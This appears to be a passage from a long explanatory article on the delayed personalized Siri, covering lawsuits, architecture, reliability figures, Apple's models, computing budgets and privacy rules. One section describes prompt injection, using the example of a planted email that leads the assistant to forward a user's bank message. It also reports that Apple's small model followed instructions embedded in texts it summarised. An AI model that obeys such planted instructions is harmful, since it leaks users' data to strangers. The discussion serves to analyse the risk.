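Investors sued separately. 9to5Mac, quoting Reuters, reported a first complaint in June 2025 from shareholders led by Eric Tucker, who said Apple had played down how long the new Siri would take. In January 2026 South Korea's National Pension Service filed a 215-page complaint on behalf of people who invested between May 2024 and May 2025. The defendants are Apple, Tim Cook, two finance chiefs, Federighi and Kelsey Peterson, who presented the flight demonstration. The case, also before Judge Wise, combines the Siri allegations with a claim that Apple misled investors about obeying a court order on App Store payments.

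Securities fraud is harder to prove than misleading advertising. Investors have to show that the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud. Apple built its defence on this point. According to a Reuters summary quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple argued that there was "no proof it knew" in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected.

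The investors counter that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" and used mock-up videos of technology that did not exist, according to their lawyers' summary in Kessler Topaz's *Apple, Inc*. These allegations are in tension, because a prototype that barely works does exist. Such a prototype is also fairly close to Federighi's own description of software that could manage basic requests and little else. The deciding evidence would be what engineers were telling executives in the spring of 2024 about how long the rest would take. If they were warning that a year was too short, that would undermine Apple's claim of high confidence.

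The investors must also link the alleged deception to their losses. Pixel Envy noted on 7 March 2025 that news of the delay had not visibly moved Apple's share price that day. The investors point to a sharp fall in the shares later, after the bank Morgan Stanley downgraded Apple, citing survey data which suggested that the delay would slow upgrades to the iPhone 16.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit on 25 February 2026. Both sides have finished their written arguments on that request, and Kessler Topaz lists no ruling.

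## Why the first version was not reliable enough

Apple built the first version of the personalized Siri on top of its existing assistant. The older software still handled familiar commands, and Apple added language-model abilities alongside it for requests that drew on the user's own data. Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri in March 2025, called the first version "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" at a press event in June 2026 and said that it "added tool calling", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

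### Two systems in one assistant

A year earlier, Bloomberg had reported, in a passage that 9to5Mac's *Apple wants to fix Siri in iOS 19, here’s how* (2025) reproduces, that Siri in iOS 18 "essentially has two brains". One handled the old commands, such as timers and phone calls. The other handled more advanced requests and would use personal data once Apple released those features. Apple already used the second when people changed a request halfway through, as Peterson did with Muir Beach and Muir Woods.

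Craig Federighi's account of the replacement implies the same two-part split, although he has not publicly described Siri as having two brains. In TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025), he said that the first version was "sort of half of the V2 architecture", and that Apple was now extending the design "across the entire Siri experience". If Apple still had to extend it, the first version must have left the rest of Siri mostly unchanged. The evidence for the split therefore includes Apple's own words as well as leaks. Apple has never explained how the software decided which half should handle a request.

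The main advantage of this design was speed. According to the Bloomberg report quoted in Tsai's *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (2025), people at Apple considered the split a "kludge" (a clumsy workaround) but thought they needed it to get the features out quickly. There was also a reasonable engineering case for it. Hundreds of millions of devices had Siri, and their owners relied on it for things like alarms. Replacing everything at once would have put these existing functions at risk along with the new features.

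Apple's executives called this step-by-step approach "climbing the hill". Siegler's *Siri Doomed Apple in AI, Just Like Alexa Did with Amazon* quotes a former executive who told the Financial Times it was "obvious" that Apple could not renew Siri that way. The former executive had the benefit of hindsight, but Siegler had argued a year earlier that Apple and Amazon were both struggling because of their existing assistants. He thinks Amazon also tried to patch Alexa before rebuilding it.

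The plan for the models also changed repeatedly, which makes it hard to build dependable software. In April 2025 The Information reported that the Siri team had been unable to settle on the basic technology. One early option, according to a former employee, was a pair of models nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Mini Mouse would run on the phone and do simple jobs such as setting an alarm, while Mighty Mouse would run in the cloud and do harder ones, such as booking an Uber to the user's next meeting. Siri's leaders then chose one large model for everything, which would have meant running Siri in the cloud after Apple had moved most of it onto the device for privacy. They kept changing direction after that, and some frustrated employees left.

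### Where the join could break

The examples below are hypothetical because Apple has not published how the first version worked internally, but any assistant with two halves has to deal with these problems.

The first problem is choosing which half handles a request. "Call the restaurant Mom mentioned" starts with the same word as the old command "Call Mom," but the older Siri would look for a contact with that name and find nobody. The request has to go to the new half, which can search the messages for the restaurant. The software must choose before either half has looked anything up, and the wording is sometimes ambiguous. "Play Jamie's podcast" could mean a podcast that Jamie hosts, which an ordinary catalogue search would find, or one that Jamie recommended in a text.

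The two halves also have to share context. Suppose Siri has just used the new half to tell the user that a flight lands at 4:10 p.m., and the user says, "Set an alarm for an hour before that." The old half sets alarms and needs a clock time, but the flight time is in the new half's record of the conversation. Some software has to work out what "that" refers to, subtract an hour, and pass 3:10 p.m. to the old half with the right date and time zone. If it loses the date, the alarm may go off on the wrong day, even though the new half found the right flight and the old half set the alarm it received.

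Repairs can also cause new faults. Suppose testers find that the alarm request above goes to the old half without the flight time. Engineers change the rule so that alarm requests with the word "before" go to the new half. The flight alarm now works, but "Set an alarm for five minutes before seven", which the old half handled well, also goes to the new half, which may answer more slowly or get it wrong. An Apple employee described this sort of work to Bloomberg as whack-a-mole: "You fix one issue, and three more crop up" (quoted in *Apple is trying to get ‘LLM Siri’ back on track*, a summary of Bloomberg's report).

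Even if the software is good at choosing which half of Siri should handle a request, that step can make old features noticeably worse. For example, if the old half sets alarms correctly 99 percent of the time, but only 97 percent of alarm requests reach it and the rest fail, alarms will work about 96 percent of the time. The failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent, even though the alarm code hasn't changed.

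The evidence that this happened at Apple comes mostly from unnamed staff. Employees told Bloomberg that individual features might look good, but "things begin to fall apart" when engineers merged the code to test them together in Siri. Former executives told the Financial Times much the same, and added that companies such as OpenAI avoided the problem by building their voice assistants from scratch. Some sources may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

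AppleInsider's *Siri may only get minor Apple Intelligence improvements before iOS 19* provides one small piece of outside evidence. It found Siri "noticeably worse at its old strengths" in the developer beta of iOS 18.4. That fits the pattern, but it was an impression of unfinished software, and betas often have unrelated bugs.

### Two-thirds to 80 percent

Bloomberg, citing several unnamed executives, reported that Federighi began using a test version of iOS 18.4 on his own phone weeks before its planned release. He was shocked to find that many of the promised features did not work, including asking Siri for a driver's licence number, which Apple had shown at WWDC.

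The only known figure for how often the features worked also comes from a leak. On 14 March 2025, a week after Apple confirmed the delay, Bloomberg reported on a private meeting of the Siri division led by Robby Walker, a senior director. According to the report, as quoted in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025), Walker said that Apple had delayed the features because of quality problems, and that the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time". That wording is Bloomberg's summary, but the report quotes Walker directly as saying the group could "make more progress to get those percentages up".

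Nobody outside Apple knows what the percentages measured. The test requests may have been ordinary, or engineers may have picked them because they were hard. "Properly" may mean only that Siri completed the whole task, or also that it did so quickly enough. The range could reflect differences between features or between weeks. It is also unclear which features the figure covers. 9to5Mac's *Apple exec slams ‘ugly and embarrassing’ Siri delays in all-hands meeting* applies it to the new Siri features in general, while BGR's *Apple's Top Siri Exec Calls AI Crisis 'Ugly' And 'Embarrassing'* applies it only to onscreen awareness, although both summarise the same Bloomberg report.

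The leaked success rate of two-thirds to 80 percent also has no baseline for comparison. *Leaked Apple Siri Meeting* (Tsai, 2025) collects reactions to the leak, including Benjamin Mayo's joke that this rate describes about half of the features Siri already had. If the older Siri did badly on the same test, the new features might have been an improvement and still not good enough to release.

If the figure is accurate, though, few people would keep using the product. Someone who made three such requests a day would see four to seven failures a week, many of them about things that matter, such as when a flight lands. Walker told the staff that the features were "not quite ready to go to the general public", although competitors "might have launched them in this state or worse".

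Walker also showed the staff several examples of the features working. According to BGR, one was finding a driver's licence number, the same request that had reportedly failed on Federighi's phone. Walker may have had a newer build or a phone with tidier data. But software that succeeds about three times in four will also do well in a demonstration and still fail often enough in a week of regular use to alarm an executive.

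### How small errors multiply

A success rate this low can occur even when every part is fairly reliable. If a request takes *n* independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probabilities multiply and the whole request succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Five steps at 95 percent each give 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. The table shows how quickly the success rate falls as steps are added.

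| Success rate of each step | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

If every request had five steps, Walker's range of two-thirds to 80 percent would mean that each step worked about 92 to 96 percent of the time. This is an illustration, not an estimate of Apple's software, because nobody outside the company knows how many steps its test requests had.

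Five is a plausible number. The flight request needs about that many, and tasks in ToolSandbox, a test that Apple researchers published in August 2024, needed an average of 3.8 tool calls. Besides making those calls, the model has to understand the request and phrase the answer.

The same arithmetic makes the last stretch of improvement difficult. To raise a five-step request from 80 percent to 99 percent reliability, engineers would have to raise each step from about 95.6 percent to 99.8 percent, which means removing more than 19 of every 20 remaining errors at each step.

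Errors tend to cluster by user. Someone with four contacts called Anna and two overlapping trips will have trouble with many requests, while someone with a tidy mailbox may have trouble with almost none. This clustering makes the overall success rate higher than the product of the success rates for each step, which assumes that the steps are independent.

Software can also recover from some errors. In one ToolSandbox task, Lu and colleagues asked the model to send a message while the phone's cellular service was off. The attempt produced an error, so the model could turn the service on and try again. If low battery mode was on, the model had to turn that off first. The error gives the model a chance to fix the problem, but it gets no error when it takes the arrival time from last year's trip.

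An average can also hide large differences between requests. If half of all requests take one step and half take ten, and each step works 95 percent of the time, the average success rate is again 77 percent. Users would find Siri reliable for simple requests, but the complicated ones Apple had advertised would fail about 40 percent of the time.

Federighi's explanation points to difficulties in the new system itself more than to a bad connection between the old and new systems. In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, he cited the open-ended range of things people might ask and the personal data that might be on their devices. Both would be difficult even for a new assistant with no older system attached. He told TechRadar that Apple had spent months making the first version work with more app actions and improving its search, which are both parts of the new system.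 The connection probably made the problem worse and may explain why familiar commands suffered, but even a perfect one would not have made Siri pick the right email.

### The decision to rebuild

Apple has explained why it changed course on three main occasions. The accounts share an outline but differ on why Apple gave up the first version and how much of it the company kept.

In June 2025 Federighi described a plan in two phases. Apple had a first design, V1, working before WWDC 2024, and was also working on V2, a "deeper end-to-end architecture". Apple spent months trying to bring V1 up to standard, but Federighi said it could "push and push and push" and still not reach the quality its customers expected. In spring 2025 it decided to move to V2 and announced the delay. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, described an error rate that Apple "felt was unacceptable".

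Federighi spoke to Apple's staff about the first version on 1 August 2025. Bloomberg obtained his remarks, and iClarified's *Tim Cook Rallies Staff on AI* (2025) quotes them. He said Apple had "initially wanted to do a hybrid architecture", combining Siri's existing system with large language models, but realized that this would not reach "Apple quality". He said the "end-to-end revamp" had produced the results Apple needed and would allow "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". AppleInsider carries the same remarks, but also from Bloomberg, so it is not an independent source. Still, the audience included people who had worked on the project and would have noticed a badly wrong account.

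In June 2026, Rockwell was less critical of the first design. "We had it working", Rockwell said, but Apple did not feel it was "really delivering on the vision and the experience" it wanted. Apple had another design that required much larger changes, and chose that instead. The team then tore the first version "to the ground" and rebuilt it.

According to all three accounts, Apple had tried to add to the existing Siri and then chose a more thorough redesign. In both public accounts, the first version worked to some extent, and the more ambitious design already existed when Apple chose it. This matches what Bloomberg's sources had said before any of the executives spoke.

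The accounts differ most on the reason. One is that the software failed too often, and the other is that it worked but fell short of a vision, which makes the decision sound like a matter of taste. The first explanation has better support. Federighi and Joswiak both gave it on the record within months of the decision, and Walker's figure supports it. Rockwell was speaking a year later at the launch of the replacement, when it was more flattering to describe the decision as ambitious than as forced. Both reasons could be true, since an assistant that understood personal requests but handled everything else in the old way would have felt uneven even if it had been reliable.

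The accounts also disagree about how much of its earlier work Apple threw away. When TechRadar asked whether V2 was a complete rebuild of Siri, Federighi said it was not a fresh start, because V1 made up about half of it. That is hard to reconcile with Rockwell's 2026 account of tearing Siri to the ground. Part of the difference may be salesmanship, since Federighi had reason in 2025 to suggest that little work had been wasted, and Rockwell had reason in 2026 to make the product sound new.

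But the project may also have grown in between. Rockwell said the team had rebuilt Siri on the new models that Amar Subramanya had just presented. Those models came out of the 2026 deal with Google, so Federighi could not have been describing that exact system in June 2025. Apple kept App Intents, but it is unknown how much of the other code it kept.

The timing of the move to V2 is also unclear. Federighi said that Apple announced the delay as soon as it realised that it had to switch, so it must have decided by early March 2025 at the latest. Yet Bloomberg reported on 14 March that Walker had told the Siri division that it could still raise the percentages. Walker may have meant the parts of V1 that Apple was carrying over into V2. Or the decision may have been more gradual and less orderly than Federighi suggested, which would fit The Information's account of a team that changed direction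 several times.

TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) notes that a company with Apple's talent could arguably have known from the start what an AI assistant would require. In June 2025, Federighi defended Apple by saying that "no one's doing it really well right now". Apple's own researchers had found that the best models of 2024 struggled with similar tasks, which supports his point about the difficulty but is also a reason not to have promised the features within a year.

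In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* reported, again from unnamed people, that testing of the rebuilt Siri had turned up new problems. Apple had planned to include the features in iOS 26.4 in March but was now considering spreading them over later versions, up to iOS 27 in September. It released the new Siri with iOS 27. If the report is right, the old half of Siri was only one source of the difficulty, because the design meant to replace it had problems too.

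### Did security play a part?

After Apple announced the delay, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested a different cause on his blog. He had a "hunch" that the delay might have to do with *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions for a language model in a message or web page the model will read.

The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it has looked up as one stream of text, with no dependable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. Suppose a stranger sends an email with the subject "Updated flight details" that includes a line telling the assistant to forward the user's most recent message from the bank to a certain address. If the user later asks what time a parent's flight lands, Siri's search finds the email because it appears to be about a flight, and passes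 its text to the model. If the model treats the hidden line as an instruction, it can call the function that sends mail, while the user may see only a normal answer about the flight.

Willison pointed out that the personalized Siri would bring together private data, functions that act on it, and text from strangers, which he called "the worst possible combination" for such attacks. He had warned about this danger in digital assistants in November 2023, and in March 2025 he thought the problem was still unsolved. Apple could reduce the risk, for example by having Siri ask the user to confirm before it sends anything. But frequent confirmations would be tiresome, and people soon learn to approve them without reading.

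The hypothesis explains why a feature that looks simple might be unusually hard to release safely. In Stratechery's *Apple AI’s Platform Pivot Potential*, the analyst Ben Thompson used it to question the common assumption that Apple was less competent than its rivals. He argued that, for anything that did not rely on personal context, their chatbots were more capable than what Apple was building. In August 2024, Willison (2024) had looked at instructions Apple gave its models for other features and judged that they "look pretty susceptible" to the same kind of attack. However, this is limited evidence about the defences Apple was planning for Siri.

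There is no direct evidence that prompt injection contributed to the delay, and Apple has not confirmed that it did. Federighi, Joswiak and Rockwell talked about quality, errors or the experience. They did not mention attacks in the remarks quoted here, and neither did Walker in the leaked passages. Their silence proves little, because companies seldom disclose security weaknesses in products they want to sell. But the employees who spoke anonymously had less reason to be discreet, and they complained about bugs.

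Apple's decisions also fit the hypothesis poorly. Moving to a new architecture would not by itself remove the danger, since the rebuilt Siri also reads messages from strangers and acts on the user's behalf. If security had been the main obstacle, Apple could have released Siri's ability to look things up first and held back the actions, but it delayed both. With lookup alone, a planted email could still have caused a false answer, but it could not have made Siri send anything. Security reviews may well have added work, but the failures that Walker and Federighi described were enough on their own to stop the release.

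Willison offered another guess a week later, after Bloomberg published Walker's figure. He suspected that reliable results were "a lot harder" to get from small models running on an iPhone than from larger ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Apple planned to send harder requests to a larger model on its servers.

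## Apple's own models and the computing power behind them

Small models make more mistakes than large ones, and Apple has published enough about its own models to show roughly how big the difference was. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published seven weeks after WWDC 2024, described the first generation of Apple Foundation Models. Apple's 2025 report of the same title described the second. Apple chose the tests in both reports and ran most of them, so the results least favorable to its models are the most convincing.

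### Fitting a model into a phone

A model's parameters have to share the phone's memory with the operating system and open apps. The iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest phone that could run Apple Intelligence, has 8 gigabytes of memory. The number of bytes needed to store a model's 3 billion parameters is 3 billion times the number of bits per parameter, divided by 8.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for 3 billion parameters |
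|---|---|
| 16 (as trained) | 6 GB |
| 3.7 (Apple's 2024 model) | 1.4 GB |
| 2 (Apple's 2025 model) | 0.75 GB |

In 2024 Apple compressed the model after training it. It divided the parameters into groups, picked 16 representative values for each group, and replaced every parameter with a four-bit number, from 0 to 15, identifying the nearest value. Some layers used two bits instead, which brought the average down to 3.7. The rounding made the model worse, so Apple trained a small adapter to correct the errors, using about 0.15 percent as much text as the original training.

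In 2025 Apple reduced each parameter to two bits, which leaves only four possible values (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 before scaling). Rounding this coarse does a lot of damage if it is applied only after training, so Apple simulated it during training to let the model adapt. Even so, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3. In a blog post about the same models, Apple (2025) had reported a 1.5 percent improvement on MMLU after compression, along with a 4.6 percent loss in mathematics. Apple did not explain the discrepancy.

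Besides its parameters, the model has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token it reads, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Based on the dimensions that Gunter and colleagues give, the 2024 model stored 2 × 26 × 8 × 128 = 53,248 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, 10,000 tokens of old messages would need about 1.1 gigabytes, almost as much as the compressed model. In 2025 Apple stored these numbers at 8 bits and let the last three-eighths of the layers reuse results from earlier ones. With the same dimensions, the 10,000 tokens would then need about a third of a gigabyte. Memory use per token matters for personal context because a search through someone's mail can easily turn up long threads.

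Apple also used *distillation*, in which a model learns partly from the predictions of another, usually stronger, model. It made the first on-device model by cutting down one with 6.4 billion parameters, then trained the result mostly on a larger model's predictions. Distillation raised the MMLU score by about 5 percent, but the on-device model's 3 billion parameters could still store only limited knowledge. Apple told developers in 2025 that it had not designed the model as "a chatbot for general world knowledge".

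### The server model

Apple has not published the size of either server model, but it wrote that the 2025 model was comparable to Llama 4 Scout, an openly available Meta model with 109 billion parameters.

The 2024 server model used all its parameters for every token. Apple trained it from scratch on 6.3 trillion tokens, followed by about another trillion in later stages. The main run used 8,192 TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Apple trained the 2025 model on about twice as much text, again using 8,192 TPUs, but of a newer type. It also changed the design to a *mixture of experts*, in which some layers contain many smaller networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This allows a larger model without a proportionate increase in computation per token.

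Apple's other main change reduced the traffic between chips. A model this large has to run on several chips, and in a common arrangement they exchange results twice per layer. Apple split the model into parallel tracks that exchange results only after a block of layers. With four-layer blocks, a 48-layer model would need 12 exchanges instead of 96.

Apple compressed the server model using a format for storing video game textures. The format packs 36 parameters into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits each, and Apple's graphics processors already have circuits that unpack it with almost no overhead. Compression lowered the model's MMLU score only from 80.0 to 79.2. It was a clever way to run a large model cheaply on Apple's own servers, but it did not improve the model's answers.

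### How the models compared

To test its 2024 models, Apple collected 1,393 prompts in categories such as brainstorming, coding, mathematics and summarising. Human graders saw two anonymous answers to each prompt and chose the better one or called it a tie. The table shows some of the results.

| Apple model and rival | Preferred Apple | Tie | Preferred rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device v. Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 47.7% | 24.2% | 28.1% |
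| On-device v. Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 29.7% | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Server v. GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 27.4% | 21.1% |
| Server v. Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 31.7% | 33.0% | 35.3% |
| Server v. GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 29.3% | 31.9% | 38.8% |

The day after the keynote, Willison (2024) summed up Apple's early results by calling the server model comparable to GPT-3.5. In the July figures, it ranks clearly above GPT-3.5 and somewhat below GPT-4. Those figures also contradict Apple's June blog post announcing the models. Apple updated the post's charts in July, but the text still says its models do better than both Llama models.

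Losing to GPT-4 by less than ten points was respectable for a company that had only recently started building such models. But Apple tested against a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, in May.

A year later, Apple compared its new server model with GPT-4o and two openly available models. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, and MGSM is a set of school math problems in several languages.

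| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple server model (2025) | 80.2 | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 84.9 | 80.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 87.5 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 |

Apple's model came last on all three tests, but human graders preferred it to Llama 4 Scout, though not to the other two. The gap to the best models was wider than the table shows. GPT-4o was by then 14 months old, and Apple left out models that work through a problem at length before answering, such as OpenAI's newer o3.

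The on-device model held up better against others of its size. It scored 67.9 on MMLU, ahead of the 66.4 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, though well behind the 75.1 of the slightly larger Qwen 3 4B. But Apple measured that 67.9 before compression. The version on people's phones scored 64.4, below the uncompressed Qwen 2.5 3B. (Qwen would also lose some quality if someone squeezed it down to two bits.)

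### What Siri needed that the tests left out

Of the abilities tested, tool calling was the closest to what the personalized Siri had to do. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, Apple's 2024 server model averaged 89.5 percent, compared with 88.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 86.2 for GPT-4. This result is evidence against the view that weak models caused the delay.

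Siri could not always use the server model, which is part of the explanation. The on-device model averaged 80.2 percent, and only 65 percent on requests that required several calls and a choice between several functions. If a request took three calls, each model performed at its average rate, and errors were independent, the server model would get all three calls right about 72 percent of the time and the on-device model about 52 percent. This supports Willison's guess about small models.

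The benchmark was also easier than Siri's job. It gives the model a request and a list of functions, then checks whether the call the model writes matches a correct one. With the flight question from the keynote, the hard part comes before that, in finding the right email. None of Apple's published scores measured how well its models:

- searched a real person's mail and messages;
- worked out what "this" on the screen referred to;
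- noticed that an earlier step had returned the wrong thing;
- asked which Anna the user meant instead of guessing.

ToolSandbox covers some of this. In the 2025 report, Apple said a better choice of training prompts had improved its result on that test by 10 percent, but it did not publish the score. Apple also described software that prevents the model from inventing a function or writing a malformed input. The model can still make a well-formed request to look up the wrong person's flight.

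Another finding from Gunter and colleagues shows how far the small model was from dependable, even at summarizing, a feature Apple did release. Graders rated 63 percent of the on-device model's message summaries as good and about 16 percent as poor, even though Apple had given the model a special adapter for the job. The standard was strict, since a fault in any one of five respects, including style, made a summary poor. Still, the task took only one step, and the model was given the right text.

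The second finding bears on Willison's other hunch, that prompt injection might have delayed the release. When Apple asked the on-device model to summarise a text containing a question or an instruction, the model tended to answer or follow it. The server model did not, and Apple used it to write correct summaries of such texts, which it added to the small model's training. Apple did not report how well this worked. It therefore knew of this weakness by July 2024 at the latest, which makes it somewhat more likely that security added to the work.

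### The dispute over chips

Training a better model takes more computing power, and in April 2025 the New York Times reported that Apple had been short of it. The article relied on five people familiar with the process, according to heise online's *Apple's CFO allegedly blocked the procurement of GPUs*. GPUs are chips originally made for graphics that can do many calculations at once, and most AI companies now train their models on them.

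According to passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook approved big AI investment in 2023, but Luca Maestri slashed*, Apple's AI chief, John Giannandrea, asked for more chips in early 2023. Apple's data centres had about 50,000 GPUs, all more than five years old, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Tim Cook approved a plan to double the team's chip budget. Luca Maestri, then the finance chief, cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved and encouraged the team to use its existing chips more efficiently.

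Several outlets misstated the numbers when they repeated the story. Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple’s AI struggles* says Maestri cut the whole budget, not just the increase, to less than half of what Cook approved. If the original budget had been $100 million, Cook would have approved $200 million. By the Times's account, Maestri would then have allowed less than $150 million, which is still an increase. In Laptop Mag's version, the team would have ended up with less than its original $100 million. MacRumors (2025) agrees with the passage that 9to5Mac quotes. All of these articles draw on the same New York Times report.

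Apple's spokeswoman told the newspaper that Apple had fulfilled Giannandrea's request over time, Laptop Mag reports. This doesn't contradict the story, because a team that asked for chips in early 2023 and received the last of them a year or two later would still have lost that time while its competitors moved quickly.

AppleInsider was sceptical because a finance chief who did this would have been saying no to the chief executive as well as to the engineers. But Cook may have approved the plan in principle and left the amount to Maestri, as chief executives often do. A stronger reason for doubt is that the sources probably included people from the AI team, who had an interest in blaming the finance department.

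Two of the newspaper's sources said that the shortage had forced the team to bargain for computing power from Google and Amazon, and that Apple used Google's chips because Nvidia's were so hard to get. Gunter and colleagues, writing for Apple, confirm that the company trained its models on Google's chips, but they do not confirm the reason. Apple trained the models with AXLearn, software it had designed for rented cloud computers and released publicly in 2023, so renting may have been partly a deliberate policy.

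### What Apple spent

*Capital spending* is the money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings, machines and servers. Apple's was $9.4 billion in the financial year it announced Apple Intelligence, down from $11.0 billion the year before, according to its *FY24 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The table compares this with rounded figures from the other companies' annual accounts.

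| Company | Financial year | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | to September 2024 | $9.4 billion |
| Meta | to December 2024 | about $37 billion |
| Microsoft | to June 2024 | about $44 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | to December 2024 | about $53 billion |

The other three each spent four to six times as much as Apple, but capital spending is only a rough guide to AI computing power. Apple's includes equipment for making its products, while much of Microsoft's and Google's pays for data centres that they rent to customers. Apple rented computing power from Google, and because rent usually counts as a running cost, most of that would not appear in Apple's capital spending.

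Apple could have afforded far more capital spending, so if it lacked the means to train a model as good as the best, money was not the reason. In the same year, it spent $94.9 billion buying back its shares, ten times its capital spending. In the year of the chip dispute, its business brought in $110.5 billion in cash, and it spent $77.6 billion on buybacks.

Apple may have been unable to get more computing power. Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2023, and a company that decided late could not catch up just by paying more. Data centres take years to build. But Apple did get 8,192 of Google's chips for a single training run, and nobody has reported that it tried to rent several times as many and failed.

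The later figures suggest that Apple mostly considered heavy spending unwise. According to figures collected by edgar.tools, its capital spending rose to $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, more than in any of the previous four years but still small next to its competitors'. Spending then fell to $6.8 billion in the nine months to June 2026, from $9.5 billion in the same months a year earlier, according to Apple's filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator. By then Apple had seen the personalized Siri fail and had reason to build more data centres if it thought a lack of them was the cause, but it agreed to use Google's technology instead.

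Although Apple cut back elsewhere, its research and development spending rose 32 percent to $45.8 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Evans (2026) in *Apple Q4 financials*. Some of that may have gone to rented computing or other companies' models, so the total doesn't show how much Apple spent on its own models.

There is a reasonable business case for Apple's restraint. If Google or Microsoft builds too many data centres, it can rent the spare capacity to other companies. Apple has no such business, so any chips it didn't need would sit idle. The delay also did no obvious harm to sales. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year to September 2026. Evans quotes the analyst Neil Cybart's calculation that Apple had $136 billion left after its costs and investments, more than Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined. That comparison flatters Apple,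 because the other four had so little left as a result of investing heavily in data centres, which will give them both the income and the models if they pay off.

The chip dispute probably helps explain why Apple's server model trailed the best ones. A team with less computing power trains smaller models and tries fewer ideas, and a year's delay in 2023 would still have mattered in 2025. The dispute explains less about why the personalized Siri failed. On the one published test of tool calling, Apple's server model had beaten models from competitors with far more computing power. More chips also would not have given Apple a good way to test its assistant on millions of people's real mailboxes.

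## How Apple's privacy rules limited its training data

Apple could not simply train or test Siri on its customers' mailboxes, because it had promised not to use them. The "privacy" that commentators often blame for Apple's trouble with AI covers three separate rules. Apple does not train its general-purpose models on what users write or do. It limits what text it gathers from the web. And it processes requests on the user's device or on servers that do not keep the data. A company could adopt any of these rules without the others. It could store every conversation for years and never train on one, or train on its users' chats while paying every publisher whose work it copied. The three rules also affected Siri to very different degrees.

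### What each rule forbids

Apple's rule on user data has barely changed since June 2024, when the company wrote that it never trained its foundation models on "our users' private personal data or user interactions". Apple repeated the promise in the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* and again in June 2026, when it introduced the models behind Siri AI. The promise covers people's mail and photos, and the word "interactions" extends it to what they ask an AI feature and how they react to the answer.

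However, the promise covers only *foundation models*, the large general-purpose ones, and Apple does learn from people's use of Siri. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, says that the company stores transcripts of Siri requests by default and may use them for up to two years. One possible use is to fine-tune (train further for a particular job) the models for Siri, search, translation and speech recognition.

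That was easy to reconcile with the promise while Siri ran mostly on older, specialised software, but Siri AI runs on the foundation models. In October 2026, *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, Apple's notice for people who agree to share more data, still listed Siri among the models that Apple may fine-tune with transcripts. Perhaps Apple does not count small add-ons such as adapters as part of the foundation model, but its notices do not specify what counts.

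Apple collects web pages with a program called Applebot, which publishers can restrict through a file called robots.txt. They can block it entirely, or let it in for search while forbidding Apple to train on what it finds. Applebot also skips pages behind a login or a paywall. Apple says it leaves out sites that compile large amounts of personal data, filters out details such as credit card numbers, and lets people object to the use of particular pages, such as their own blog. Apple also licenses some text from publishers, which it described in 2024 as "a limited amount".

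Apple has not said how much text it lost to the opt-outs, but its collection kept growing. In the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple reported that its web data covered hundreds of billions of pages. Some of the growth came from relaxing Apple's quality filters, which had been discarding good pages. More newspaper archives might have improved the model's knowledge of the world, but they would not have taught it to pick the email with the right flight from several similar ones. For the personalized Siri, the web rule was probably the least important of Apple's three privacy rules.

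The processing rule is different because Apple built it into its machines. Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it, so Apple would have no old requests to train on even if it changed its policy. A company that had kept its users' data could start training on it after such a change. A privacy notice from September 2026 lists what Apple may still collect, and the table compares this with the other routes a request can take.

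| Type of request | What Apple may keep |
|---|---|
| Siri request with default settings (February 2026) | Transcript, type of request and whether Siri completed it |
| Siri request from someone who opted in to help improve Siri | Also the audio, Siri's reply and some of the links the person opened |
| Apple Intelligence request on Private Cloud Compute | Approximate size, feature used and time taken |
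| Apple Intelligence request handled on the device | No individual content; noisy group statistics if the owner shares analytics |

### What a stored conversation teaches

Suppose a user asks when their mother's flight lands. The assistant answers 4:10 p.m., using an email about last year's trip, and the user replies, "No, the one this Thursday." A company that stored the whole exchange could see how the user phrased the question, which emails the search found, which one the model used, and how the user corrected the answer.

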